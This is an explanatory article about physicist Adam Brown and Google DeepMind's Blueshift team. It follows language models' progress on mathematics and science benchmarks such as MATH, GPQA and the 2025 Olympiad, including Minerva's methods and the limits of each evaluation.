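# Adam Brown and Google DeepMind's Blueshift team: training AI to reason in mathematics and science

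## Who Adam Brown is and what the Blueshift team does

Adam Brown is a theoretical physicist at Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Until at least the summer of 2026, he led its Blueshift team, which works on making language models better at mathematics and science. A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and solve problems in words. Blueshift was part of Google Research by 2022, when its members wrote much of the paper on Minerva, an early model for quantitative problems. Brown has become the team's best-known public voice, mostly through lectures and podcast interviews about how these models may affect physics.

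### From black holes to language models

Brown studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, earned a doctorate at Columbia and then held posts in the physics departments at Princeton and Stanford, where he taught general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. *Adam Brown*, a short biography from the Aspen Center for Physics, lists research topics ranging from the big bang and the multiverse to quantum computation and space elevators. He joined Google in 2018.

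Brown's physics already involved computation. When he moved to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher, around 2012, theorists had begun to argue about whether black holes have insides. *The Complexity Conundrum*, by the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop (2017), profiled his part in that argument. Stephen Hawking had found in 1974 that black holes slowly radiate their energy away. If quantum mechanics holds, information about whatever fell in must come back out in the radiation. This requires each new particle of radiation to be entangled (correlated in a way only quantum mechanics allows) with the radiation that left earlier. But each particle is also entangled with a twin that fell inside, and quantum mechanics forbids both entanglements at once. In 2012 four physicists in California proposed that the entanglement with the twin breaks, releasing a blast of energy, or "firewall", at the black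 hole's edge. This conflicts with general relativity, which treats the edge as an ordinary patch of space.

Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden proposed a resolution in 2013. To detect the contradiction, an observer would have to decode the radiation on a quantum computer before jumping in, and the black hole would evaporate long before the computer finished. Brown won a $37,500 grant to develop this idea into a statement about physical law, modelled on the uncertainty principle. He told Waldrop that a question in quantum gravity may have no definite answer if answering it would take an exponentially long computation. Douglas Stanford, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was less sure about the underlying argument, because a practical limit on computation may last only until somebody finds a faster algorithm.

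In *Adam Brown*, a December 2024 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Brown about another of his papers, on mining black holes for energy. Earlier proposals would lower a scoop on a rope close to a black hole's edge to pull out radiation, making the time to empty the black hole proportional to its mass. Without mining, that time grows with the cube of the mass, so a black hole twice as massive takes eight times as long to empty. Brown showed that no rope is strong enough for its weight to make the scoop work, so mining would not improve on the cubic growth. The speed of light limits how strong a rope of a given weight can be, and even a rope at that limit can barely hold itself up.

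Patel also asked whether Brown saw any chronology in his two careers. Brown said he didn't impose narratives on them, but he described writing physics papers one at a time as "retail" and AI research as contributing to the "wholesale production of knowledge". If a physicist doesn't write a paper, nobody else may write it for years, or ever, whereas in computer science somebody else would soon do the same work. But he argued that the stakes in AI are so large that bringing progress forward by even a few days could matter more than all the physics papers he ever wrote.

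Patel found this puzzling because people usually say modern physics is slow because the easy discoveries are gone, while Brown seemed to imply that a few more physicists would speed it up a lot. Brown agreed that the easy discoveries were mostly gone, and attributed the difference partly to the number of researchers. He guessed that 100 to 300 people work in his narrow field of high-energy theory, compared with many thousands in AI research.

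His argument seems to explain why he stays in AI better than why he moved there. It depends on language models changing the world, and in 2018 the findings that made many researchers expect this were still two years away. He has kept a connection to physics. Stanford University's notice for a talk he gave in April 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, lists a visiting appointment there. But he has largely stopped writing papers, according to *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲：未来会有数十亿超人级AI爱因斯坦* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of a lecture he gave at the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Canada. He has written about forty, and now regards writing them by hand as something of a guilty pleasure.

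### The team and its leaders

Blueshift's name was in print by July 2022, in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper about whether language models can handle problems longer than those they trained on. Nine of the ten people who wrote it gave their affiliation as "Google Research, Blueshift Team". The ten include Behnam Neyshabur, a computer scientist who had been at Google since 2019, but not Brown.

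On his homepage, *Behnam Neyshabur*, Neyshabur writes that he co-led Blueshift before he joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, in late 2024. He doesn't name his co-lead or say when they began sharing the job. In December 2024 Patel introduced Brown as "a founder and lead" of the team, which by then belonged to Google DeepMind. "A founder" allows for others, so the two descriptions are consistent with a shared leadership that ended when Neyshabur left, with Brown in charge afterwards. It is harder to establish who ran the group in 2022 and what year it was founded.

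The Aspen Center for Physics named Brown as Blueshift's leader when it announced a public lecture for January 2026, and 机器之心 also described him that way on July 4. The laboratory's leadership changed in August. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Hassabis would become chairman, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, would run the unit, and that chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving with several colleagues to start a company. The article did not mention Brown or Blueshift. Brown's position since August is unconfirmed, though it seems likelier than not that a team leader some levels down stayed where he was.

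The team's stated aim has widened from mathematics to science. In 2024 Patel said Blueshift was "cracking math and reasoning"; when he interviewed Brown again in 2026, he changed this to "science and reasoning". These are an interviewer's phrases, so they are weak evidence that Google's plans changed. Brown's abstract for the April 2025 talk at Stanford had already described teaching language models "science and reasoning". Neyshabur, writing with hindsight, dates his own goal of building a general AI scientist to 2021, which would make mathematics a step towards science from the start.

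The same abstract gives a rough record of how Brown rated the models. At Stanford University, he wrote that over half a decade they had leapt "from preschooler to undergraduate and beyond". For a later colloquium at the Perimeter Institute, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, he replaced "undergraduate" with "graduate student" and changed little else. He had used a different comparison for a public talk at the Aspen Center for Physics, *Training Sand to Think*, in which the models go from babbling preschoolers to gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for school students. School levels are an imprecise measure of models whose skills are so uneven, and talk abstracts are written partly to attract an audience.

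### Whose results they are

Public accounts often confuse what Brown, Blueshift and Google each did, most clearly in the case of Minerva. Neyshabur's publication list gives fourteen authors for the Minerva paper, including all nine people who signed the July 2022 paper as Blueshift members, but not Brown. Minerva was therefore largely Blueshift's work, and the author list suggests it was not Brown's. He may have helped in ways that don't earn authorship, but it would be inaccurate to call him its creator.

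Brown's individual contribution to Gemini, Google's main family of language models, is hard to identify. Gemini's technical reports are credited collectively to the "Gemini Team", and the groups behind them are very large. The Aspen Center for Physics calls Brown a "core contributor" to Gemini, which indicates that he had a real part in the work but doesn't show which part was his.

Other groups at Google DeepMind also work on mathematics, so a headline about the laboratory's work in the field may have nothing to do with Blueshift. According to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*, Kohli founded and leads a separate unit for AI in science, whose systems include AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The unit also made AlphaEvolve, an agent built on language models.

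Summaries of talks add to the confusion. 机器之心 credits "Brown's team" with the version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. When a lecturer says "we", he could mean his team, the Gemini project or the whole company, and a summariser has to pick one.

### How a language model learns

Brown likes to say that language models are grown, while ordinary software is programmed. Language models work by predicting text. A model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes the probability of each possible next token. After "The Earth goes round the", a good model might give "Sun" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

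In training, the software already has the true next token and can score the model's guess. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The software then nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make the error a little smaller. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters. Brown says leading models have several trillion, up from around a billion a decade ago but still far fewer than the roughly hundred trillion connections in a human brain. Nobody sets these numbers by hand, which is what he means by "grown".

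Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which the model does this over huge amounts of text. By Brown's rough account, the output is still babble after a million words. Somewhere between tens of millions and billions of words, the sentences become grammatical but stiff. After tens of trillions, about the whole internet, the model can hold a fluent conversation on almost anything. But it is still only continuing text. If it is given "What is the boiling point of water?", it may well produce another quiz question, because questions often come in lists.

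Post-training makes the model useful. Brown compares this stage to a finishing school, where the model learns to be polite and helpful, according to Video Highlight's *Training Sand to Think*, a machine-generated summary of the Perimeter lecture. The comparison leaves out the part that matters most for mathematics, in which developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, check the final answers with a program, and train the model further on the attempts that reached the right answer.

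Brown gives physicists some credit for the boom that followed. They are fond of power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For example, if a person doubled in height but kept the same proportions, their surface area would increase four times and their weight eight times. In 2020 several researchers with backgrounds in physics found such a relation for language models, called a scaling law. As computing power, data and model size grow together, prediction error falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In its simplest form, the error is $E = kC^{-a}$, where *C* is computing power and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers measure. If *a* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the error by about 11 percent. The relation still held when researchers later extended the line by eight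 orders of magnitude.

That regularity gave investors a reason to spend money. Brown estimated that over the past decade, the computing power used in leading training runs grew about fourfold a year while spending grew about 2.7-fold, which implies that each dollar bought roughly one and a half times as much computing as the year before. He also stressed better algorithms, but the two summaries of his lecture differ on how strongly. 机器之心 reports that he ranked algorithms above computing power as the main driver of progress, while Video Highlight reports only that they played a critical role.

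A scaling law describes a model's error in predicting text, and lower error doesn't necessarily make the model better at mathematics. In the Blueshift paper of July 2022, for example, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them further on examples of one task, then tested them on longer instances of it. A simple case would be training a model to add three-digit numbers and then giving it ten-digit ones. The models did badly, and larger models had the same weakness. Putting worked examples in the prompt and asking for the steps of the solution before the answer greatly improved results on longer problems.

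Researchers now usually call such written steps a chain of thought. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps lets it do more computation before it answers. To calculate 47 × 36, for example, it can first write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282. It can then read those results and only has to add them to get 1,692. But one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

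Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers, to find out whether any of this works. If a model gets 60 of 1,000 questions right, it scores 6 percent, and anyone can compare that with another model's score or a person's. A benchmark can become unreliable if its questions leak into the training text, because a high score then reflects memory. It can also stop being useful for comparing the best models if they all score close to 100 percent.

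## Minerva and the MATH benchmark, 2022 to 2024

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In 2021 language models solved less than 10 percent of the problems they were tested on, and by the end of 2024 the best model solved about 95 percent. Much of that improvement came in June 2022, when Blueshift's Minerva raised the best published score from 6.9 percent to 50.3 percent.

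### What researchers expected in 2021

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With The MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark. Each problem has one final answer, such as a number or a formula, so a program can mark it. In one problem, Tom owns six marbles, of which three are yellow and indistinguishable and the others are red, green and blue, and the solver must say how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because he can take two yellows or any of the six pairs of different colours. Other problems are much harder. Difficulty runs from level 1 to level 5, and level 5 includes questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong students.

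The score of 6.9 percent came from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 5.2 percent, though without the extra mathematical training GPT-2 had. The models got up to 15 percent of the easiest level right, which is hard to do by guessing when the answer can be any number or formula, and even their wrong solutions could be coherent and on topic. Brown's account, as 机器之心 summarises it, is therefore a little harsh in saying that models then did hardly better than guessing because they couldn't even understand the questions.

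Brown compares this with 40 percent for a computer science doctoral student and 90 percent for a three-time Olympiad gold medallist. Both figures come from a test in which Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random problems to six university students, who had an hour and did all calculations by hand. The doctoral student, who didn't like mathematics, got 8 right. The medallist got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips. With only 20 problems, the standard error on a score of 40 percent is about 11 percentage points, so the human scores are only a rough guide.

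Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the scaling trend continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40 percent on MATH, and they concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. Their GPT-2 results lead to the same figure. A fifteenfold increase in size, from the smallest model to the largest, raised the score from 5.4 to 6.9 percent, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, starting from roughly $10^9$ parameters.

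The weakness of this estimate is that it varies only model size. Results in the same paper already hinted that data could matter more. After training on a large collection of mathematical exercises, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as one 130 times larger that had not been trained on them. The models also became less accurate when they wrote out a solution before giving the answer, which looks odd in hindsight.

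Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, also commissioned forecasts in 2021 from people who predict events for prize money. Their central estimates were 12.7 percent for June 2022 and about 52 percent for 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 estimate was so high. Google published Minerva's 50.3 percent on 30 June 2022, the date of the first forecast. In the abstract of a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt wrote that progress had been much faster than predicted. His own forecast for the next result was more accurate. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, that result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly lower than he had expected.

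### How Minerva worked

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by continuing to train PaLM, Google's general language model at the time, on technical text. They did this for three sizes of PaLM, with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. The task was still to predict the next token, and the main novelty was the text.

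The new material totaled 38.5 billion tokens. About 21 billion came from papers on arXiv, an online archive where scientists post their work, and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary text of the kind PaLM had already been trained on made up another 5 percent of the training mix, presumably to preserve the models' general language ability.

Much of the work went into keeping the notation intact. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explained in *Minerva*, the team's blog post, that standard software for cleaning web pages often strips out symbols and formatting. This does little harm to a news story, but if an equation loses its superscript, $2^{10}$ becomes 210, and a model trained on many such pages learns from false statements. The team instead searched for the code that web pages use to display formulas and kept the formulas with their structure preserved, mostly in LaTeX, the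 typesetting language that mathematicians use. About a fifth of the pages stored their mathematics in another format, which the team discarded.

The largest model got the least of this training, at 26 billion tokens, or less than one pass through the new material. The smallest got 164 billion, or about four passes. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model "highly undertrained", so its scores probably understate what the method could do at that size.

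To test a model on MATH, the team placed four problems with worked solutions in the prompt, followed by the new problem. Each solution ended with a fixed sentence giving the final answer, followed by "I hope it is correct." The model followed the same format, so a program could find its final answer and compare it with the official one, ignoring the working. Algebra software treated equivalent forms, such as $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$, as the same. Minerva had no calculator and couldn't run code, so it had to do all its arithmetic by predicting digits.

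Further training on MATH's own practice problems didn't help. The smallest Minerva's score fell from 14.1 percent to about 13 percent, while the same training raised the smallest PaLM's score from 1.5 percent to as much as 5.6 percent. Training on technical text had apparently already given Minerva most of what it could gain from the practice problems.

### Majority voting

The software picks tokens partly by chance, so it can produce many different solutions to the same problem. For its best scores on MATH, the team generated 256 solutions per problem with the two smaller models and 64 with the largest, then took the most common final answer. This is called majority voting, although an answer can win with less than half the votes.

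Suppose a model gives the right answer to the marble problem, 7, in 40 percent of its solutions. In 20 percent it leaves out the pair of yellow marbles and gets 6. In 15 percent it treats the yellow marbles as different from one another and gets 15. The remaining 25 percent are spread over many other answers. A single solution is more likely to be wrong than right, but out of 100 solutions, about 40 will give 7 and only about 20 will give 6, so 7 almost always wins the vote.

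Voting removes random errors, but it reinforces an error that the model makes consistently. Now suppose the model leaves out the yellow pair and gets 6 in 45 percent of its solutions, and gets the correct answer, 7, in only 30 percent. The vote will usually give 6, and generating more solutions makes that wrong result more likely. A single solution would be right 30 percent of the time.

A close vote also needs many solutions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two most common answers, a rough estimate by Lewkowycz and colleagues puts the number needed to separate them with 95 percent confidence at

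$$k \approx \frac{4}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

In the first example the gap is 0.2, which requires 100 solutions, while a gap of 0.05 would require 1,600. In practice most of the benefit came early, and voting with 64 solutions achieved 97 percent of the accuracy it eventually reached on MATH.

With the 62-billion-parameter model, a single randomly sampled solution was right 21.8 percent of the time, and voting raised this to 42.0 percent. Choosing the solution the model rated most probable reached only 23.8 percent. For 84.5 percent of the problems, at least one of the 256 solutions had the right final answer. Some of those answers were right by luck, but the team estimated that excluding them would still leave more than 68 percent of the problems. On roughly a quarter of MATH, then, the model could produce a sound solution that voting failed to select.

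### What Minerva could solve

The team also tested Minerva on 272 university-level problems from courses that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publishes online. They include 97 in solid-state chemistry, 53 in astronomy and 11 in special relativity. The vote used 64 solutions for each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tests.

| Model | MATH, one solution | MATH, vote | University science, one solution | University science, vote |
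|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | – |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1 | 25.4 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4 | – | 5.9 | – |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6 | 43.4 | 12.9 | 23.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8 | – | 7.1 | – |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6 | 50.3 | 17.6 | 30.8 |

Training on technical text made a bigger difference than size. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH with about one sixtieth of the parameters. For the largest model, the new training added about 25 points and voting added another 17. Neither gain required the new kind of algorithm that Hendrycks and colleagues had thought would probably be necessary. Minerva's method also included writing out steps, which had reduced accuracy in 2021.

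The jump from 6.9 percent to 50.3 percent exaggerates how far Minerva was ahead of other models in 2022. The lower number was a year old and came from GPT-2. When the team tested a then-current OpenAI model, davinci-002, it scored 19.1 percent on MATH with one solution per problem. Minerva's comparable score was still much higher, at 33.6 percent.

Minerva's often-quoted score of nearly a third on the university problems, about 84 out of 272, is its score with voting. With one solution per problem, the largest model solved about 48. The set left out problems that asked for a proof or a short explanation, because a program couldn't mark them. On Poland's national school exam in mathematics, the 62-billion-parameter model got 57 percent, equal to the country's average in 2021, and the largest model got 65 percent.

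### Mistakes, lucky answers and memorisation

The team took 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved and the 8-billion-parameter model didn't, and sorted the smaller model's mistakes. Faulty reasoning accounted for 82, faulty calculation for 70, misreading the question for 22, and relying on a false fact for 16. In one calculation error, the problem gave $\sqrt{400} = \sqrt{81} + \sqrt{n}$. The model dropped the square roots, which made *n* equal to 319. The right answer is 121, because 20 = 9 + 11. Because the sample includes only problems that the larger model solved, it is less informative about those that defeated every version of Minerva.

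A right answer can also follow from bad reasoning. The team read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random problems, 20 from each level, and estimated that about 8 percent of its right answers had incomplete or incorrect working. At level 5 the figure was 30 percent, but it rests on a handful of solutions because the model got few of those 20 problems right. It isn't always clear whether the working is sound. One problem is to count the ways Mary can put six identical plants on three window sills. Minerva's solution refers to "8 total objects", takes a coefficient from the expansion of $(x+y)^8$ and reaches 28, which is right. The standard method is to line up the six plants with two dividers between the sills, then choose which two of the eight places hold the dividers. Minerva's solution doesn't mention dividers, but the paper lists it as a success.

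The team also could not check such working automatically. Lean makes automatic checking possible, but only after somebody has translated the problem into it. Dyer and Gur-Ari presented the choice as a trade-off between verification and the far wider range of problems Minerva could attempt without it.

Memorisation was a more serious worry, because some MATH problems and their solutions are on the web. The team searched the training web pages for text similar to the 100 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's right answer had won the largest share of votes. They read the 250 closest matches and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Removing solutions that closely resembled the official ones and counting the votes again made little difference.

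These tests make it unlikely that Minerva was mostly reciting memorised answers. Its results on the altered problems are good evidence, because a memorised answer would be wrong once the numbers changed, though there were only twenty such problems. The search did not cover the general text on which PaLM was first trained, so it can't rule out every leak. None of the tests could show whether Minerva had learned general methods or a large stock of familiar solution patterns.

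### Longer problems

Minerva's addition became much less reliable as the numbers got longer. The largest model correctly added 10-digit numbers over 80 percent of the time, but 18-digit numbers only a little over 20 percent of the time. A person who knows how to carry can use the same procedure for both.

Blueshift's July 2022 study of length generalisation examined this kind of failure in LaMDA, another Google model. One of its tasks was parity, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and says whether the number of ones is even or odd. Starting with "even" and switching at each one in the string gives the right answer for any length. Anil and colleagues trained models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. All the models did well on the lengths they had trained on but badly on longer strings.

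They then fixed the length at 30 digits and varied only the number of ones. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was right every time within that range and no better than chance outside it. It had probably learned to count all the ones at once and associate each total with "even" or "odd", which doesn't work for totals that weren't in its training data.

Training models to write out their steps didn't solve the problem when the prompt had no worked examples. With both further training and worked examples, a 128-billion-parameter model had a roughly constant error rate per step throughout the solution. Errors still accumulate at a constant rate per step, but gradually. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, a 20-step solution is free of errors about 82 percent of the time and a 40-step solution about 67 percent.

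### How models used up MATH

In May 2024 Google reported, with little publicity, results for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained specially for mathematics. According to Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research*, the results appeared in a technical report that had grown from 77 to 153 pages since April. Google tried to imitate the long thinking that mathematicians do before they write anything down by giving the model more computing time for each problem.

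This version scored 80.6 percent on MATH with one solution per problem. It scored 91.1 percent when it generated 256 solutions and a selection step chose one, according to the passage Zafar quotes in *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*. Google labelled the second score "rm@256", where "rm" probably stands for "reward model", a model trained to score solutions. A good reward model can choose a right answer that occurs only a few times in 256 attempts, which majority voting can't do, so it could recover some of the sound solutions that Minerva's method had discarded.

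The ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.7 percent. Synthedia found it unclear how much of the specialised model's improvement came from special training and how much from extra computing time. The specialised model gained about 13 of its 23 additional points with a single solution, so those points did not come from selecting between solutions. But it may have used more computing on that one solution than the ordinary model did.

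Google described 91.1 percent as on a par with a human expert. If that refers to the medallist's 90 percent, the comparison is between the best of 256 attempts at each problem and one person's hour on 20 problems. Google also reported better scores on HiddenMath, its own set of problems that were not in the model's training data, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain all of the progress.

Blueshift probably helped build this model, but its role is poorly documented. In his 2026 lecture, Brown described a system that reached 90 percent on MATH by the middle of 2024, and 机器之心 attributes that system to his team. The date and score closely match those of the specialised Gemini, but they don't show that Blueshift built it alone.

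General models soon caught up. A newer Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in September 2024 with no mathematical specialisation, scored 82.8 percent on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, according to Vals AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro, 002*. Brown recalled that off-the-shelf models had nearly full marks six months after the party. His recollection roughly matches the result of a public forecasting question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed on 1 January 2025 with a best score of 94.8 percent. Models took longer to solve the hardest problems, those at level 5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro of May 2024 at 41 percent on that level and the best model since at 98 percent.

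## Graduate exams, the 2025 Olympiad and the dispute over understanding

Once models scored nearly full marks on MATH, Brown needed harder tests. In his lectures he relies on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, exams from his own teaching at Stanford, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. He takes the results as evidence that language models really understand mathematics and physics. In a public debate released in December 2025, he defended that view against Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks language models will not lead to human-like intelligence.

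### GPQA and the look-alike questions

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", so that a web search wouldn't help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour on average. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding mistakes they identified afterwards. Brown's figure for experts, about 70 percent, lies between those last two scores.

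Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts didn't. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the benchmark came out. Guessing gives 25 percent, so if GPT-4 knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew only about 19 percent of the answers. By the autumn of 2026, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* was 96.3 percent. Summaries of Brown's 2026 lecture at the Perimeter Institute disagree on when models neared full marks. Video Highlight gives early 2025, while 机器之心 says models passed the experts during 2024 and 2025 and neared full marks only in 2026. The later date is more plausible, since the leader in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, at 95.45 percent, is a model from February 2026.

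Developers don't seem to have inflated these scores. Epoch AI re-ran the test on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most reported results closely matched its own. The comparison with experts is inexact, though, because the 65 percent comes from all 448 questions, whereas the Diamond set contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly. The last few points before 100 percent also mean little, because a model that scores 96.3 percent misses only about seven questions, and some questions appear to be flawed. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a manual check of three questions, of which one probably has a wrong official answer, one is ambiguous and one repeats a wrong option.

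Brown said researchers checked whether leaked answers explained the high scores by writing new questions of the same kind that had never been online, and that scores hardly fell. 机器之心 credits his team with this work, while Video Highlight says only "researchers". Neither gives the scores or the number of questions.

The size of the drop is a poor measure of memorisation in any case. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the old answers and can solve a share *t* of such questions without help. It scores $m + (1-m)t$ on the old questions and $t$ on the new ones, so the drop is

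$$m(1-t).$$

If *t* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.3, the drop is only 3 points, although the model has memorised nearly a third of the answers. The score on the new questions is therefore the important result. If it was high, as Brown's account implies, the models can solve questions like these without having seen them. But methods that solve the old questions often solve new ones of the same kind, so a model that relies on familiar solution patterns could still pass this test, as it could with Minerva's altered problems.

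### Brown's Stanford exams

Brown tested models on an exam that was harder to leak, an old final from his graduate course in general relativity. In December 2024 he told Patel that models had scored zero three years earlier and performed like a weak student a year earlier. In the past couple of months they had started getting nearly everything right, so he was retiring the exam.

In the 2026 lecture, Brown reported that AI had gone on to earn full marks on his final exams in general relativity and quantum mechanics within 18 months. He had probably already told Patel about the relativity result, so the quantum mechanics result is the new evidence. The 18 months can't cover all of the improvement in relativity, because he had earlier said it took about three years to go from zero to nearly full marks.

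A private test by one examiner has some advantages. The questions stayed the same, so the change in marks came from the models. Brown had also marked students' answers to the same questions, so he could compare the models with people, which most benchmarks don't allow. But he hasn't published the questions, the marks or the names of the models, and he helps build such models for a living. Generous marking might turn a B into an A, but it is unlikely to turn a zero into a near-perfect mark, so the improvement is believable even if the exact marks are unreliable. It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond his courses, because Brown said the exam was perhaps easy for a graduate course, and textbooks cover the subject thoroughly.

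### Turning words into mathematics

Patel asked what it takes to do well on such an exam besides having read the textbooks. Brown answered that a typical physics problem has two parts. The solver uses knowledge of physics to turn the words into a mathematical question, and then answers it. He thought the first part might be something only language models could do, while other software could help with the second.

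A problem reproduced by Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, shows both parts. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, and a rope ties them together at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball sits on top. If each ball weighs *P*, what is the tension *T* in the rope? The solver has to notice that the four centres form a regular tetrahedron, which fixes the angle at which the top ball pushes on the others. Call the strength of each push *N*. The upward forces on the top ball must carry its weight, and on each lower ball the outward push must balance the pull of the rope:

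$$3N\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} = P, \qquad \frac{N}{\sqrt{3}} = \sqrt{3}\,T.$$

The rest is algebra. The second equation gives $N = 3T$, and putting that into the first gives $T = P/(3\sqrt{6})$, or about 0.14*P*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found this answer, but the benchmark's marking software gave it zero. The official answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same number written differently.

Good test questions have also become expensive. Brown told Patel that a few years earlier, models would fail standard high-school problems he took from the internet. By late 2024 his colleagues had to hire people with doctorates, who might come up with one great problem a day.

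Even questions written by experts are often faulty. Ansari and colleagues, a mostly Yale-based team that thanks Brown for useful conversations, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to flawed questions or official answers, 95 to bad marking and only 19 to the model. One of the six was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions across many subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that part rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the physicists removed 86 of the 202 physics questions as flawed.

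Most of that rise comes from how the team chose which questions to check. They looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so removing some was bound to raise its score. The model's original score amounts to about 95 right answers, which would be 82 percent of the 116 questions left. The removals may all have been justified, but faulty questions that the model happened to pass stayed in. The audit gives good reason to think the published scores were too low, but it can't show exactly by how much. High scores on such questions also don't show that a model can do research. The same team tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and couldn't fully solve any of them.

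### The 2025 Olympiad

Unlike GPQA, the Olympiad requires contestants to write full proofs. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and reached silver-medal standard with 28 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. According to 机器之心, a Turing Award winner had told Brown that language models would never solve Olympiad problems, because doing so requires real creativity.

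In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the Olympiad's six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering. For the Olympiad, Google trained it further on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, gave it access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips for the contest to its instructions.

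The Olympiad's coordinators marked the model's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". That is much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct final answer, which Minerva sometimes reached with faulty working. But the coordinators confirmed only the solutions and did not examine the model or how Google ran it, so the only evidence that it kept to the time limit and had no human help is Google's own statement.

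OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6.

The announcement doesn't support the claim, made in summaries of Brown's lecture, that the Gemini version was his team's system. Thang Luong led the technical work and coordinated the overall project with Edward Lockhart. The fuller credits in AI Singapore's repost of the announcement (2025) name separate leaders for training data, training, evaluation and running the model. Brown is not among them. His name comes near the end of a long list of people whom Luong and Lockhart thank for "support, collaboration, and advice". The key contributors do include Vinay Ramasesh, who had worked on Minerva, so Blueshift may have had some part in what was a much larger project led by others.

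### The reversed surgeon riddle

Brown also shows his audiences a failure. In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon sees the boy and says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume surgeons are men. Models answer the riddle easily because they have seen it thousands of times in training.

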